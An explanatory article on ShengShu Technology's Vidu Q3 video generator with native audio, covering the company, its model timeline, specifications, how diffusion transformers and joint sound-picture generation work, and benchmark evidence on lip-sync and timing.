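# Vidu Q3: ShengShu Technology's AI video model with native audio

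## What ShengShu announced in January 2026

Vidu is an online service that turns written descriptions and pictures into short videos. Its maker, ShengShu Technology, is a Beijing start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, and it has released a string of AI models under the Vidu name since April 2024. On 30 January 2026 it announced Vidu Q3, which makes clips of up to 16 seconds and generates the sound together with the picture. (A clip, here and below, is the video file that a model returns for one request.)

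The main source for the announcement is a company press release, ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Showcases “China Speed” in Advancing AI Video Into Production* (2026). Newspapers such as Utusan Malaysia ran it from PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' own announcements, so the superlatives in it are ShengShu's. It covers four products:

- Vidu Q3, the new model for video with sound.
- Vidu Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro, a version of the older Q2 model that takes two videos and four images as references, and lets users add, remove or change parts of a video without generating all of it again.
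- Reference Hub, a shared library of more than 200 ready-made "subjects" for use in new videos. The word is broader than it sounds: the eight categories include camera movement and mood as well as character performance.
- Vidu Agent 1.0, a tool that plans and makes a whole video at one click. Users can now upload their own background music, remove the narration and edit by storyboard.

ShengShu had already launched the agent six weeks earlier. ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Launches One-Click AI Video Creation Agent to Redefine Ad Production* (2025) describes it as a way to turn images into finished videos of 15 to 30 seconds. The agent assembles several shots to make videos longer than 16 seconds. The January release refers to "Reference Hub 2.0" but also presents it as new, so it is unclear whether there was an earlier version.

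ShengShu made the announcement during what it called its Global Creativity Week. The release has a Singapore dateline but gives no venue, so the week may have taken place in Singapore, online, or somewhere else. Singapore is a common dateline for the company, and ShengShu Technology (2026) used it again in May for an advertising tool called Vidu Claw. However, *Vidu Unveils the World’s First AI Solution for Animated Series Production* (2026), which covers a demonstration at the SXSW festival in Austin, has an Austin dateline.

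### The company

A team from Tsinghua University founded ShengShu in March 2023, but sources differ on which institute the team came from. Zhang (2025), in *China's ShengShu Updates AI Video Generator to Rival Sora, Veo*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, names the Institute for AI Industry Research. Newsgd places the core members in the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where ShengShu's founder and chief scientist, Jun Zhu, is deputy dean. The co-founder and chief technology officer, Fan Bao, earned a doctorate under Zhu, according to 钟 (2026), in *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元*, a report on the company's plans for a stock market listing.

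Yihang Luo, the chief executive quoted in the January release, previously ran the AI unit of Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Luo took over in March 2025 from Jiayu Tang, a co-founder who became president. Zhang (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that ShengShu wanted Luo's industry contacts and experience in selling technology. The company has since begun to call Luo "Co-founder and CEO", including in its September presentation of a model for robots (ShengShu Technology, 2026), although Luo arrived two years after the founding.

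### From Vidu to Vidu Q4

Q3 is one step in a sequence of models that is now more than two years long:

- 27 April 2024: ShengShu and Tsinghua unveil Vidu at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. The press release that Publicnow (2024) carried promises 16-second clips in 1080p, a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, from a text prompt. OpenAI's Sora, which had appeared about two months before, could manage 60 seconds, as Jiang, in *China unveils Sora challenger*, pointed out.
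- July 2024: Vidu opens to the public worldwide, with much shorter clips. Yicai's *Chinese Startup Shengshu AI Launches Sora-Like Text-to-Video Tool* gives their length as five or eight seconds; South China Morning Post's *Sora finds new rival* mentions a four-second clip that takes 30 seconds to make.
- 21 April 2025: Vidu Q1 comes out, by the date in TestingCatalog's *ShengShu rolls out Vidu Q1 with full-stack AI video and audio generation* (2025). It turns two still images and a prompt into a five-second clip. The same service could now make music and sound effects, but from text instructions of their own, as TechNode's *ShengShu rolls out Vidu Q1* (2025) describes.
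- 21 October 2025: ShengShu adds new reference features to Vidu Q2, which can blend up to seven images of faces, places or props into one video. Yicai's Zhang tried it on an argument between a Chinese-speaking chairman and an English-speaking executive. The lips matched both languages, but the voices were emotionally flat.
- 30 January 2026: Vidu Q3.
- April 2026: Q3 gets a reference function of its own, with ShengShu Technology's *ShengShu Launches Vidu Q3 Reference-to-Video with Expanded Visual and Audio Capabilities* (2026).
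- October 2026: ShengShu opens a preview of Vidu Q4.

ShengShu has since released a preview of Vidu Q4, so the January announcement no longer describes its latest model. ifanr's hands-on test, *我用 Vidu Q4 Preview 把奥特曼和 Dario 凑成男团，跳起了 APT* (2026), directed readers to Vidu's Chinese website to try the preview and described it as a first version for creators, with the full release still to come. ifanr had early access and offered its readers an invitation code. The preview accepts up to 15 reference images and three reference recordings, and it produces video at up to 4K. The maximum length is still 16 seconds, according to Chinaz's *生数科技重磅发布 Vidu Q4 预览版 支持 4K 输出*.

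ShengShu had already demonstrated 16-second clips in April 2024, but the clips it sold for well over a year afterward ran four to ten seconds. Q3 made the 16-second length available to users and added sound.

### What Q3 can do, on paper

Vidu's product page and its table for programmers, *GETTING STARTED*, give Q3's specification. Cloudflare, an American internet company that resells access to the model, describes its two versions in *Vidu Q3 Pro* and *Vidu Q3 Turbo*. Turbo is faster than Pro but has the same limits on length and resolution.

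| Property | Vidu Q3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 16 seconds | Vidu, Cloudflare |
| Resolution | 540p, 720p or 1080p | Vidu, Cloudflare |
| Frame rate | 24 frames per second | Vidu |
| Input | Text, a first image, or a first and a last image | Vidu, Cloudflare |
| Sound | Dialogue, voiceover, effects and music | Vidu |
| Speech | English, Japanese or Chinese, with several speakers | Vidu |

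These limits are fairly reliable, since customers' software has to work within them. Cloudflare's interface, for example, accepts durations from 1 to 16 seconds, in whole seconds. Sound is on by default, but the customer can turn it off.

The rest of the specification is less precise. Vidu advertises "frame-accurate" camera control. The programmers' table lists "intelligent mirror cutting", which almost certainly means cutting between shots within a clip, because the Chinese character for "mirror" also stands for a camera shot. ShengShu Technology's January release adds precise lip-sync (the match between a speaker's mouth and the speech) and text that the model draws as part of the picture, such as a shop sign, rather than text added in editing. Cloudflare's interface has no settings for any of these features or for language, so the customer has to describe them in the prompt, which can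 run to 5,000 characters. "Frame-accurate" is therefore a claim about how closely Q3 follows written instructions, which can't be verified from a specification.

### How a video generator works

ShengShu did not describe Q3's internal design in the release, but it did point to its earlier U-ViT design. Global Times reported when the first Vidu appeared that U-ViT combines two techniques, diffusion and the transformer. *Vidu* (Bao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presented that first model. Most current video generators share the same basic design, which the single request below illustrates. The numbers in the example are typical of such systems and are not ShengShu's.

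Cloudflare's page for Q3 Pro has a sample prompt, "A golden retriever running through a sunlit meadow in slow motion", for a five-second clip at 720p. At 24 frames per second, the clip needs 120 frames. Each frame has 1,280 by 720 pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour. The whole clip therefore needs about 332 million numbers, far too many for the main model to work on directly.

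The first component, the video autoencoder, deals with this using two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the video from it. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt video, so the networks learn to keep what viewers notice and discard the rest. If the encoder shrinks the video eightfold in width and height and fourfold in time, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position, the latent for the retriever clip measures 160 by 90 by 30 positions. It holds about 6.9 million numbers, 48 times fewer than the video.

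During training, the encoder turned a huge collection of real videos into latents. There is no retriever video to compress when the system generates a new clip, so the encoder is used only if the user supplies an image. The system starts by filling a latent of the right size with random numbers, which would look like static if decoded immediately.

Turning the static into a dog is the job of the diffusion model, which makes images, video or sound by removing noise step by step from random data. In training it sees real latents with noise mixed in. One common recipe is

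$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon$

where $z$ is the latent of a real video, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture $z_t$, the value of $t$ and a caption of the video, and has to predict $\varepsilon - z$, the direction that leads from the clean latent to the noise. To generate, the system goes the other way. It starts at $t=1$, asks the network for the direction, takes a small step against it, and repeats this perhaps 50 times until $t$ reaches 0. The early steps settle the large things, such as where the meadow ends and the sky begins and which way the dog is running. Fur and blades of grass come late.

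In most recent systems, the network that makes these predictions is a transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens. In video, a token is a small block of the compressed picture over a short time. If each token covers two by two positions of the latent, the retriever clip becomes 80 × 45 × 30 = 108,000 tokens, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels for a sixth of a second. Through an operation called attention, every token takes in information from the others, with more weight given to the relevant ones. This keeps the clip consistent. For example, a patch of the dog's ear in the fourth second can draw on the same ear in the first, so the ear keeps its colour and shape. A language model turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and the video tokens draw on those too, so "slow motion" should make the dog's legs move only a little from one slice of time to the next.

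After denoising, the decoder expands the latent into 120 frames, and the system packs them into a video file.

The model removes noise from the whole latent at the same time, rather than finishing the first second of video before starting the next. In ShengShu's release, "a single pass" means that one run, made up of many steps, produces the entire clip without joining separately made pieces.

### The claims in the release

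What comes out of the steps above is silent, and the first of the claims that ShengShu Technology makes in the January release is about sound. There are seven that someone outside the company can check, at least in part:

- Q3 has "native audio". The model generates the sound together with the picture, and no second system adds it afterwards.
- Q3 is "long-form". This is ShengShu's word for clips of up to 16 seconds, and the industry has no agreed threshold.
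- Q3 is the industry's first long-form model with native audio. Whether that holds depends on what competitors had on the market by 30 January 2026, and on where "long" begins.
- Q3 ranked "No.1 in China and No.2 globally" with Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models.
- "Anything can serve as a reference". This is about Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro. Q3 took no references at all beyond a first and a last image until April.
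- Generation runs "up to 200 times" faster. ShengShu credits this to TurboDiffusion, a method it released with a Tsinghua laboratory in late 2025, and gives no speed for Q3 itself.
- Vidu is ready for production, meaning that studios and advertisers can use it for daily work as well as for experiments. ShengShu supports this with its own usage figures and the names of a few customers.

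## Native audio: generating sound and picture together

With native audio, a model generates sound and picture together, so each can influence the other while both are unfinished. The term refers to this method and doesn't guarantee good or even well-timed sound. In one large comparison, a silent video model paired with a separate sound model had better timing than two of three joint models.

Suppose someone asks for a clip in which a woman drops a cup, it breaks on the kitchen floor, and she says "That was my mother's." There are at least four ways to get the sound:

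- Native audio: one model produces the fall, the crash, the moving lips and the voice in the same run.
- A video-to-audio model: one system makes a silent clip, and a second system makes a soundtrack to fit it, usually with the help of a text description. *VidAudio-Bench* (2026) tests models of this kind on 1,634 pairs of videos and texts.
- A talking face: the speech comes first, from an actor or a speech synthesiser, and a model animates a face to match the recording. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) presents one such model, which works from a still frame and a soundtrack.
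- Library music: software picks a finished track and lays it under the clip, whatever the clip shows.

In practice, the approaches differ in what has to be finished first. A video-to-audio model can fairly easily put the crash on the frame where the cup lands, because the landing is visible. Adding the woman's sentence is much harder, because her lips already move in some pattern in the silent clip, and no voice will fit unless the video model happened to shape them for those exact words. A talking-face model can make the lips follow the voice closely, but someone has to get the crash from elsewhere and place it. Joint generation, at least in principle, keeps both sound and picture adjustable until the end.

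### One network, two noise levels

ShengShu's founders worked on generating two kinds of data in one diffusion process well before Vidu existed. *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniDiffuser, a model for images and text. Fan Bao and Jun Zhu co-wrote the paper, which lists ShengShu as an affiliation. UniDiffuser did not generate sound, but the researchers expected the method to extend easily to other kinds of data, and the same logic applies to generating sound and video together.

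The diffusion model described above for the retriever clip works on one noisy latent with one noise level. UniDiffuser works on two, $x$ and $y$, and gives each its own level. If $x$ is the picture and $y$ the sound, training goes like this:

1. Take a real clip with its real sound.
2. Draw a noise level $t$ for the picture and another, $s$, for the sound. The two draws are independent, and each level runs up to a maximum $T$, by default 1,000.
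3. Add that much noise to each, which gives $x_t$ and $y_s$.
4. Have the network predict the noise in both, and adjust it to reduce the error

$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y_s, t, s) - [\epsilon^x, \epsilon^y] \rVert^2$

Here $\epsilon^x$ and $\epsilon^y$ are the noise that went into the picture and the sound, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of both.

Because the two levels are independent, training covers every combination, including a nearly clean crash with a picture that is almost all static. Two extremes are especially useful. At level 0 there is no noise, so the network can take that half as given. At level $T$ practically nothing of the original survives, so that half carries no information and the network in effect ignores it. One trained network can therefore do several jobs, depending on the levels:

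| Picture level | Sound level | What the network generates |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $t$ | Picture and sound together |
| 0 | $s$ | Sound for a finished picture |
| $t$ | 0 | A picture for finished sound |
| $t$ | $T$ | A picture, regardless of sound |
| $T$ | $s$ | Sound, regardless of picture |

So one network can handle native audio, video-to-audio and the talking face, with a different setting for each. To make the cup clip with native audio, the system starts both picture and sound at level $T$ and lowers the two levels together to 0.

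The same property helps with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes diffusion models follow their instructions more closely. The system makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. For a picture that has to fit a given sound $y_0$, the calculation is

$\hat\epsilon^x = (1+g)\,\epsilon^x_\theta(x_t, y_0, t, 0) - g\,\epsilon^x_\theta(x_t, \epsilon^y, t, T)$

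where $g$ sets the strength. Other models need a special empty input for the second prediction, whereas UniDiffuser just needs pure noise in place of the sound. With images and text, Bao and colleagues improved both the quality of the images and their match to the text with $g$ at around 6. Guidance also works when the system generates both halves together. In that case it exaggerates the difference between "the picture, given this sound so far" and "the picture, whatever the sound", and does the same for the sound, which pushes the two towards agreement.

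### Separate streams for sound and picture

Sound is tiny next to video. The picture in the five-second retriever clip takes about 332 million numbers, while five seconds of sound in one channel, at 48,000 samples a second, take 240,000. An audio autoencoder compresses these much as the video autoencoder compresses frames. If it leaves 25 tokens for each second, the sound adds 125 tokens to the picture's 108,000. (These are again typical numbers and not ShengShu's.)

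Many developers give the two kinds of token separate streams. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, describe this layout for Ovi, LTX-2 and JavisDiT, three models with published designs. One transformer processes the video tokens and another the audio tokens, and each block of a transformer contains three kinds of attention:

- Self-attention within the stream. A patch of the woman's sleeve draws on other patches of picture, and a moment of her voice draws on other moments of sound.
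- Cross-attention to the text, through which both streams receive the prompt.
- Cross-attention between the streams, through which audio tokens draw on video tokens and the reverse.

Seedance 1.5 pro, from ByteDance, also has two branches with a module that connects them, according to *OmniVChat* (2026).

For cross-attention to help with timing, the model needs to know which audio and video tokens belong to the same moment. In the retriever example, a video token covers a sixth of a second, while an audio token at 25 per second covers 40 milliseconds, so the twelfth video token in time and the twelfth audio token come from quite different moments. A standard solution is to label each token in both streams with its position on a shared timeline. Audio tokens from two seconds into the clip can then give most weight to video tokens from about the same moment.

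Both latents for the cup clip start as noise. In the early denoising steps, the video stream might determine roughly when the cup falls, while the audio stream forms a rough loudness pattern of quiet, then a burst, then a voice. If the cup is set to hit the floor at 2.0 seconds but the burst is forming at 2.3, cross-attention gives each stream information about the mismatch, and the next steps can move the burst earlier, the landing later, or both. Later steps might then fill in the ring of the porcelain and the lips closing on the "m" of "mother's".

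Other models use a single-stream design. JavisDiT++, a successor to JavisDiT, puts all the tokens into one long sequence where every token can draw on every other, though sound and picture keep separate layers for some of the processing. *OmniVChat* describes Seedance 2.0 as one architecture that generates both sound and picture. UniDiffuser, which uses a single transformer, is closer to this family.

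How much the sound and picture actually influence each other in such models is an empirical question, and the answer so far is a little embarrassing. If the prompt specifies a porcelain cup on a tiled floor, two models with no connection at all could produce a matching crash and picture, since each would be following the same text. Jung and colleagues therefore left details out of the prompt and measured what they call intrinsic jointness,

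$J(c) = \Pr(z^a = z^v \mid c)$

This is the probability, given the prompt $c$, that a missing detail is the same in the sound ($z^a$) as in the picture ($z^v$). For the cup, this detail could be whether it is porcelain or tin.

They used instruments, animals and speakers instead of cups. Each subject came at three levels of detail, such as "guitar", "string instrument" and "musical instrument", and four open models made 100 clips for each prompt. One classifier identified the instrument from the picture alone and another from the sound alone. Agreement between the two generally fell as the prompts became vaguer. At the vaguest level, most of the models did hardly better than a baseline that paired the sound of one clip with the picture of another, so a viewer could easily see a guitar and hear a trumpet.

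Jung and colleagues also switched off the attention between sound and picture. This made the results much worse in LTX-2 and its update LTX-2.3, slightly worse in JavisDiT and barely worse in JavisDiT++, so the JavisDiT models made little use of the connection. In another experiment, they included the instrument's name in the prompt for only the sound or only the picture. In the LTX models, the modality that didn't receive the name sometimes still produced the right instrument, but much less often than when it did receive it.

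These results cover what happens in a clip more than when it happens. All four models are open, and the best commercial models may do better. Extra training with a method Jung and colleagues call JointREPA made sound and picture more consistent in both models they tried it on. Still, generating sound and picture together isn't enough to make them agree.

### What is known about Q3

It isn't known whether Q3 uses any of these designs. Neither Vidu's product page nor the January release explains how Q3 handles sound, including whether it has one stream or two. Vidu says picture, speech, effects and music are "generated together for tight timing", which is a claim of native audio in the full sense. It also promises "one clean export", but a service could provide that by running two models and merging the results.

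An outsider could look for evidence of whether Vidu Q3 generates sound and picture together by running the same prompt with sound on and then off, using the same seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). If the picture never changed, the sound would probably come from a later stage, since in a joint model the sound affects the picture. The test would need many repeats, because Alibaba Cloud's *Vidu-文生视频API参考*, a guide for programmers who use Vidu through Alibaba, warns that the same seed doesn't always give the same clip.

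Some resellers offer a switch for background music, but it is probably left over from earlier models and is weak evidence that Q3's music comes from a library. WaveSpeedAI's *Vidu Q3 Pro Text To Video* has separate switches for synchronised audio and music, both on by default. Scenario's *Shengshu Technology* describes an older Vidu model whose audio setting only added background music, and WaveSpeedAI's *Vidu Text-to-Video Q2* also offers optional music. For Q3, WaveSpeedAI notes that Vidu's own documentation uses a single audio setting. Neither Alibaba Cloud nor Novita AI's *Vidu Q3 Pro Text-to-Video* has a music switch for Q3.

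The resellers disagree about what the audio setting turns on. Novita AI lists dialogue and sound effects, while Alibaba Cloud lists background music or sound effects and leaves the setting off by default. Q3 may generate speech and effects natively but not music.

Good lip-sync wouldn't settle the matter either, because Vidu had it before Q3. In Zhang's test, Q2 gave the chairman an angry face and accurate lip movements, but its voices had less feeling than those of Google's Veo 3.1. It is unclear how Q2 produced the voices. Alibaba Cloud's audio setting works only with Q3, and not with Q2's text-to-video. An angry face with a flat voice might result if a speech synthesiser made the voice and a video model then animated the face to match, but it could also come from a joint model that was bad at speech.

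### How far out of sync is too far

At 24 frames per second, each frame lasts 41.7 milliseconds. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets broadcasting standards, gives limits for television in its recommendation BT.1359:

| | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers begin to notice | 45 ms (1.1 frames) | 125 ms (3 frames) |
| No longer acceptable | 90 ms (2.2 frames) | 185 ms (4.4 frames) |

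The limits are looser for late sound, probably because people are used to it. Sound travels more slowly than light, so we hear a distant event after we see it. Viewers may well notice a crash that comes two frames before the cup lands, but most won't notice one that comes two frames after.

Researchers usually measure how well speech is synchronized with mouth movements using SyncNet, a network that turns both into comparable sets of numbers. In the version *UUBench* (2026) describes, the software shifts the sound from one second early to one second late in 40-millisecond steps to find the best match. Sync-D is the distance between mouth and speech at the best offset, so lower is better. Sync-C is how much closer the match is at that offset than at a typical one, so higher is better.

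Both scores therefore describe the best offset, so a voice that trails the lips by a constant third of a second can still score well. *UUBench* includes a control with the sound 320 milliseconds late, far beyond the broadcasting limits. Sync-C in this control ranged from 1.0 to 7.7. Real recordings averaged 7.9 in *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on a talking-face model, although the clips were different. The delay did increase the distance at the original timing, which was 14.2 to 17.0, compared with 8.0 to 12.7 at the best offset.

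*Avatar V* also shows a second weakness. The model scored 8.97 on Sync-C, well above the score for real recordings of people speaking. Its videos can hardly be better synchronized than real recordings, so something else presumably raises the SyncNet score too, perhaps unusually clear mouth movements.

For sounds such as the crash, researchers often use Synchformer, which estimates the offset between sound and picture. It chooses among offsets 0.2 seconds apart, so it can detect a crash that comes half a second late but is too coarse to check the broadcasting limits. Even so, it may be the best automatic measure. *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared several measures on real, well-synchronised clips with controlled distortions. Synchformer tracked timing errors best, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on 150 clips, where 1 would be perfect. The weakest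 was AV-Align, which matches peaks of movement to the starts of sounds.

Speech also has to come from the right person. *MSAVBench* (2026) scores this separately from overall offset and lip-sync, so a clip would lose points if the woman's sentence played while a man beside her moved his lips.

None of these measures replaces human viewers. *VA-Judger* (2026) tested seven automatic measures, including ones for quality and timing, and found that they picked the clip people preferred only 50% to 57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The timing measures may still measure timing well, since people weigh much else when they choose between clips, but a good score is a poor guide to which clip people will like. *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats human judgement as the reference standard.

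*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) reports a test in which people compare two anonymous clips made from the same prompt. They judge the picture with the sound off, then turn the sound on and answer separate questions about speech, synchrony and sound quality. Each question has at least about 200 comparisons. A similar test would be a good way to check Q3.

### Joint models against separate ones

*VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between native audio and sound added afterwards. It tests three joint models, Google's Veo 3 Fast, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Alibaba's Wan 2.5 Preview, against six pairs of models. Each pair combines a silent video model (Seedance 1.0 Lite, Kling 2.5 Turbo or Wan 2.2) with a video-to-audio model (MMAudio or ThinkSound).

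The test has 778 text prompts and 521 images in seven categories, including animals, music, human sounds and imaginary worlds. Eight of its 15 measures come from specialised networks, such as Synchformer for timing and a SyncNet-style score for lip sync. The other seven come from a general AI model that rates each clip or answers specific questions about it, such as whether it contains a sound named in the prompt.

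Some of the results for text prompts:

| System | Speech quality (higher is better) | Lip-sync (higher is better) | Timing error (lower is better) | Sound details correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 Fast | 3.07 | 3.29 | 0.518 | 80.0% |
| Sora 2 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 0.717 | 80.8% |
| Wan 2.5 Preview | 2.56 | 3.67 | 0.462 | 79.9% |
| Seedance + MMAudio | 2.35 | 1.74 | 0.479 | 67.4% |
| Seedance + ThinkSound | 2.27 | 2.79 | 0.573 | 67.0% |
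| Kling + MMAudio | 2.47 | 1.74 | 0.562 | 73.0% |
| Kling + ThinkSound | 2.37 | 2.14 | 0.595 | 69.3% |

The joint models are clearly better on speech quality and sound details, but not on timing. Seedance with MMAudio had a smaller timing error than Veo 3 and Sora 2, and only Wan 2.5 had a smaller one. The same was true when the systems started from an image. In that test, Seedance with MMAudio also scored highest of all nine systems for how well sound and picture fit together, though its 4.918 out of 5 was practically tied with Veo 3's 4.906. Seedance with ThinkSound was even slightly better than Sora 2 on lip-sync.

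This makes sense for an event like the breaking cup. A video-to-audio model has the finished picture and can time the crash to the cup's landing, whereas a joint model has to generate picture and sound at once. *VABench* gives a similar example in its supplement, where Kling with MMAudio was asked for a thunderstorm and correctly placed the thunder after the lightning.

Hua and colleagues credit joint training for the overall lead of the joint models. Their experiment can't really show this, because none of the joint models shares a video model with any of the pairs. The closest comparison is between two versions of Wan. Wan 2.5 scored 3.67 on lip-sync, while Wan 2.2 scored 1.40 with MMAudio and 1.56 with ThinkSound, but Wan 2.5 is also the newer model.

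The lip-sync column also compares joint generation with a weak way of adding speech, because MMAudio and ThinkSound are mainly for effects, ambience and music. A speech synthesiser followed by a talking-face model would be much harder to beat on the woman's sentence. The supplement includes a suggestion to add specialised voice models to the pairs.

The smaller differences between systems may also be unreliable. Even the best systems have timing errors averaging about half a second, far outside the broadcasting limits. Part of that error probably comes from clips of music or background noise, which contain no clear event for Synchformer to time. Hua and colleagues found a strong correlation between their scores and the ratings of six professional evaluators, but the evaluators rated only three of the nine systems, so each correlation is based on three data points.

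Human sounds were the hardest category for every system. They are also what ShengShu needs most, since it sells Q3 for short dramas and other stories with dialogue.

### Q3's speech and lip-sync

VABench came out in December 2025, before Q3, and no later benchmark appears to include a synchrony score for Q3. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026) covers seven joint models, among them Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 Omni and Veo 3.1, the kind of rivals that would make a comparison with Q3 useful.

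*Vidu Q3 Review*, a hands-on test on AIAI.com, is the most specific outside account, and it is unfavourable. Although it found that the sound suited the mood and pace of a scene, such as a night-time city chase with footsteps and traffic that blended in naturally, it lists "no lip-synced dialogue" among the limitations. It adds that small effects, such as a key turning in a lock, may be mistimed. In the cup clip, the crash might then come slightly before or after the cup lands, and the woman's lips wouldn't match her words.

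This contradicts Vidu's product page, which advertises perfectly aligned sound and conversations between several speakers, and Novita AI's documentation, which lists dialogue as part of Q3's audio. AIAI.com sells access to Q3, so it had no obvious reason to invent a flaw. But the review includes no dialogue prompts, measurements or clip count, and the reviewer may have taken the limitation from an outdated feature list instead of testing it. The review is weak evidence that Q3 can't do lip-sync at all, and somewhat better evidence that fine timing was unreliable.

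A few dozen clips of people speaking English, Japanese and Chinese would largely settle the question if they were scored at their original timing and shown to native speakers.

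## How long a clip can be, and why

Vidu Q3 can generate clips of up to 16 seconds, which is long for one run of a video generator but short by most other standards. When ShengShu and Tsinghua unveiled the first Vidu, which had the same limit, Xinhua's *China-developed text-to-video large AI model unveiled in Beijing* (2024) quoted a description of its "extended duration", while Jiang pointed out that Sora's clips ran to a minute.

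"Long-form" usually describes a finished work. The Chinese streaming company iQIYI (2026) uses it for professional film and television, and DomoAI (2026), an online video service, uses it for stories that users build scene by scene around one character. In its January release, ShengShu Technology calls Q3 long-form because of its 16-second clips, but also uses the term for customers' "long-form narrative projects", which presumably run longer.

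There are four different things that people may mean by the length of an AI video:

- The length of a single pass. This is where Q3 has its limit of 16 seconds. Cloudflare's *Pixverse v6* gives 15 seconds for one rival.
- The length of an extended clip. The model receives the last frames of a finished clip and generates what comes next. Vidu sells extensions of one to seven seconds.
- The length of a film joined from clips. A person or a program generates the shots separately and edits them together, as Vidu Agent does. Such a film can have any length.
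- The length of a continuous stream. The model generates video while the user watches, and has no planned end.

"One click" can refer to any of these. Sun (2024), writing for TMTPost, reported in June 2024 that Vidu could generate 32 seconds of video with one click, and CGTN (2024) repeated the figure that August. Neither report says whether the model did this in one pass, and joining clips can also take one click, as it does with Vidu Agent.

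### Sixteen seconds in 2024

Q3's longest clips are no longer than those ShengShu's researchers had already shown with the first Vidu. In their May 2024 paper on that model, Bao and colleagues described 1080p video of up to 16 seconds "in a single generation". Many earlier models made clips of one fixed length, such as four seconds. Bao and colleagues trained Vidu on videos of many lengths, so it could generate clips of any length up to 16 seconds. They treated a still image as a one-frame video.

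A single clip could also contain more than one shot, so the "seamless shot transitions" in the January release had a precedent. Given a prompt about a sculptor working on a clay bust, Vidu cut between camera angles, and the sculptor looked the same from shot to shot. In another example, the camera moved through an old man's pocket watch into a city of gears.

The paper does not mention sound, which Q3 later added to clips of this length. It presents selected examples without scores or a count of failures, so it shows that Vidu could make such clips but not how often it succeeded.

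Customers got something shorter. ShengShu's table and change log for programmers, together with press reports from the first launch, give these limits:

| Model | Available from | Clip length |
|---|---|---|
| First public Vidu | 30 July 2024 | 4 or 8 seconds |
| Vidu 2.0 | Not stated | 4 or 8 seconds |
| Vidu Q1 | April 2025 | 5 seconds |
| Vidu Q2 | September 2025 | Up to 8 seconds, then 10 from 13 November |
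| Vidu Q3 | 27 January 2026 | 1 to 16 seconds |

The first row comes from Shenzhen Daily's *Shengshu AI launches video tool globally* (2024) and KrASIA, which both give four or eight seconds. The Q2 and Q3 dates come from Vidu's change log, *API REFERENCE*. Its entry for the day Q2 reached ten seconds also includes "direct output" of sound with picture for some kinds of request, but doesn't explain the method.

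### U-ViT and the diffusion transformer

The first Vidu could handle clips of different lengths because its main network, U-ViT, was a transformer, which accepts sequences of varying length. ShengShu's founders had helped design U-ViT before the company existed. *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for images in September of that year.

At the time, most diffusion models for images used a U-Net. This kind of network shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. U-ViT keeps the shortcuts but replaces the rest with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It works like this:

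1. U-ViT cuts the noisy picture, or its latent, into small patches and turns each patch into a token.
2. The noise level becomes a token as well, and so does each piece of the text prompt. All the tokens go into one sequence, so a patch can draw directly on a word.
3. The sequence passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Long skip connections, the counterpart of the U-Net's shortcuts, link the first block to the last, the second to the second-last, and so on. The largest version has 29 blocks and 14 such links.
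4. A final layer turns the patch tokens into a prediction of the noise.

At each link, the network combines the tokens from the main path, $h_m$, with those from the earlier block, $h_s$:

$h = W\,[h_m ; h_s]$

The brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, and $W$ is a matrix learned in training. Adding $h_s$ to $h_m$ instead didn't help when Bao and colleagues tried it. Each transformer block already adds its input to its output, so $h_m$ already contains a trace of $h_s$. The links matter because the network has to predict noise in fine detail, and a deep stack of blocks can lose that detail.

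For video, the patches also extend over time. A longer clip gives the network more tokens, but the network itself stays the same.

In January, ShengShu said that U-ViT "pioneered the integration of diffusion and transformer frameworks". The obvious rival for that title is the Diffusion Transformer, or DiT, which Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, published three months after U-ViT:

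| | U-ViT | DiT |
|---|---|---|
| First published | September 2022 | December 2022 |
| How the noise level enters | As a token | By rescaling the numbers inside each block |
| Long skip connections | Yes | No |
| Best FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels | 2.29 | 2.27 |

FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The two scores are practically the same.

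The two teams reached opposite conclusions about how to give the model the noise level. Bao and colleagues got better images by making it a token. When Peebles and Xie tried extra tokens, their FID was nearly twice as high as with rescaling. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) suggests an explanation. In its tests of a small U-ViT trained with and without long skip connections, the extra tokens worked well only with those connections.

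U-ViT came before DiT, but it wasn't the first diffusion model to use a transformer. In August 2022, *Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model* (Yang, Shih and colleagues) described GenViT, a diffusion model that uses a vision transformer. Bao and colleagues discuss GenViT and another predecessor, VQ-Diffusion. U-ViT did much better than GenViT on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, with an FID of 3.11 against 20.20, although it was also four times as large. "Pioneered" is fair if it means that U-ViT was among the first and showed that a transformer could match a U-Net.

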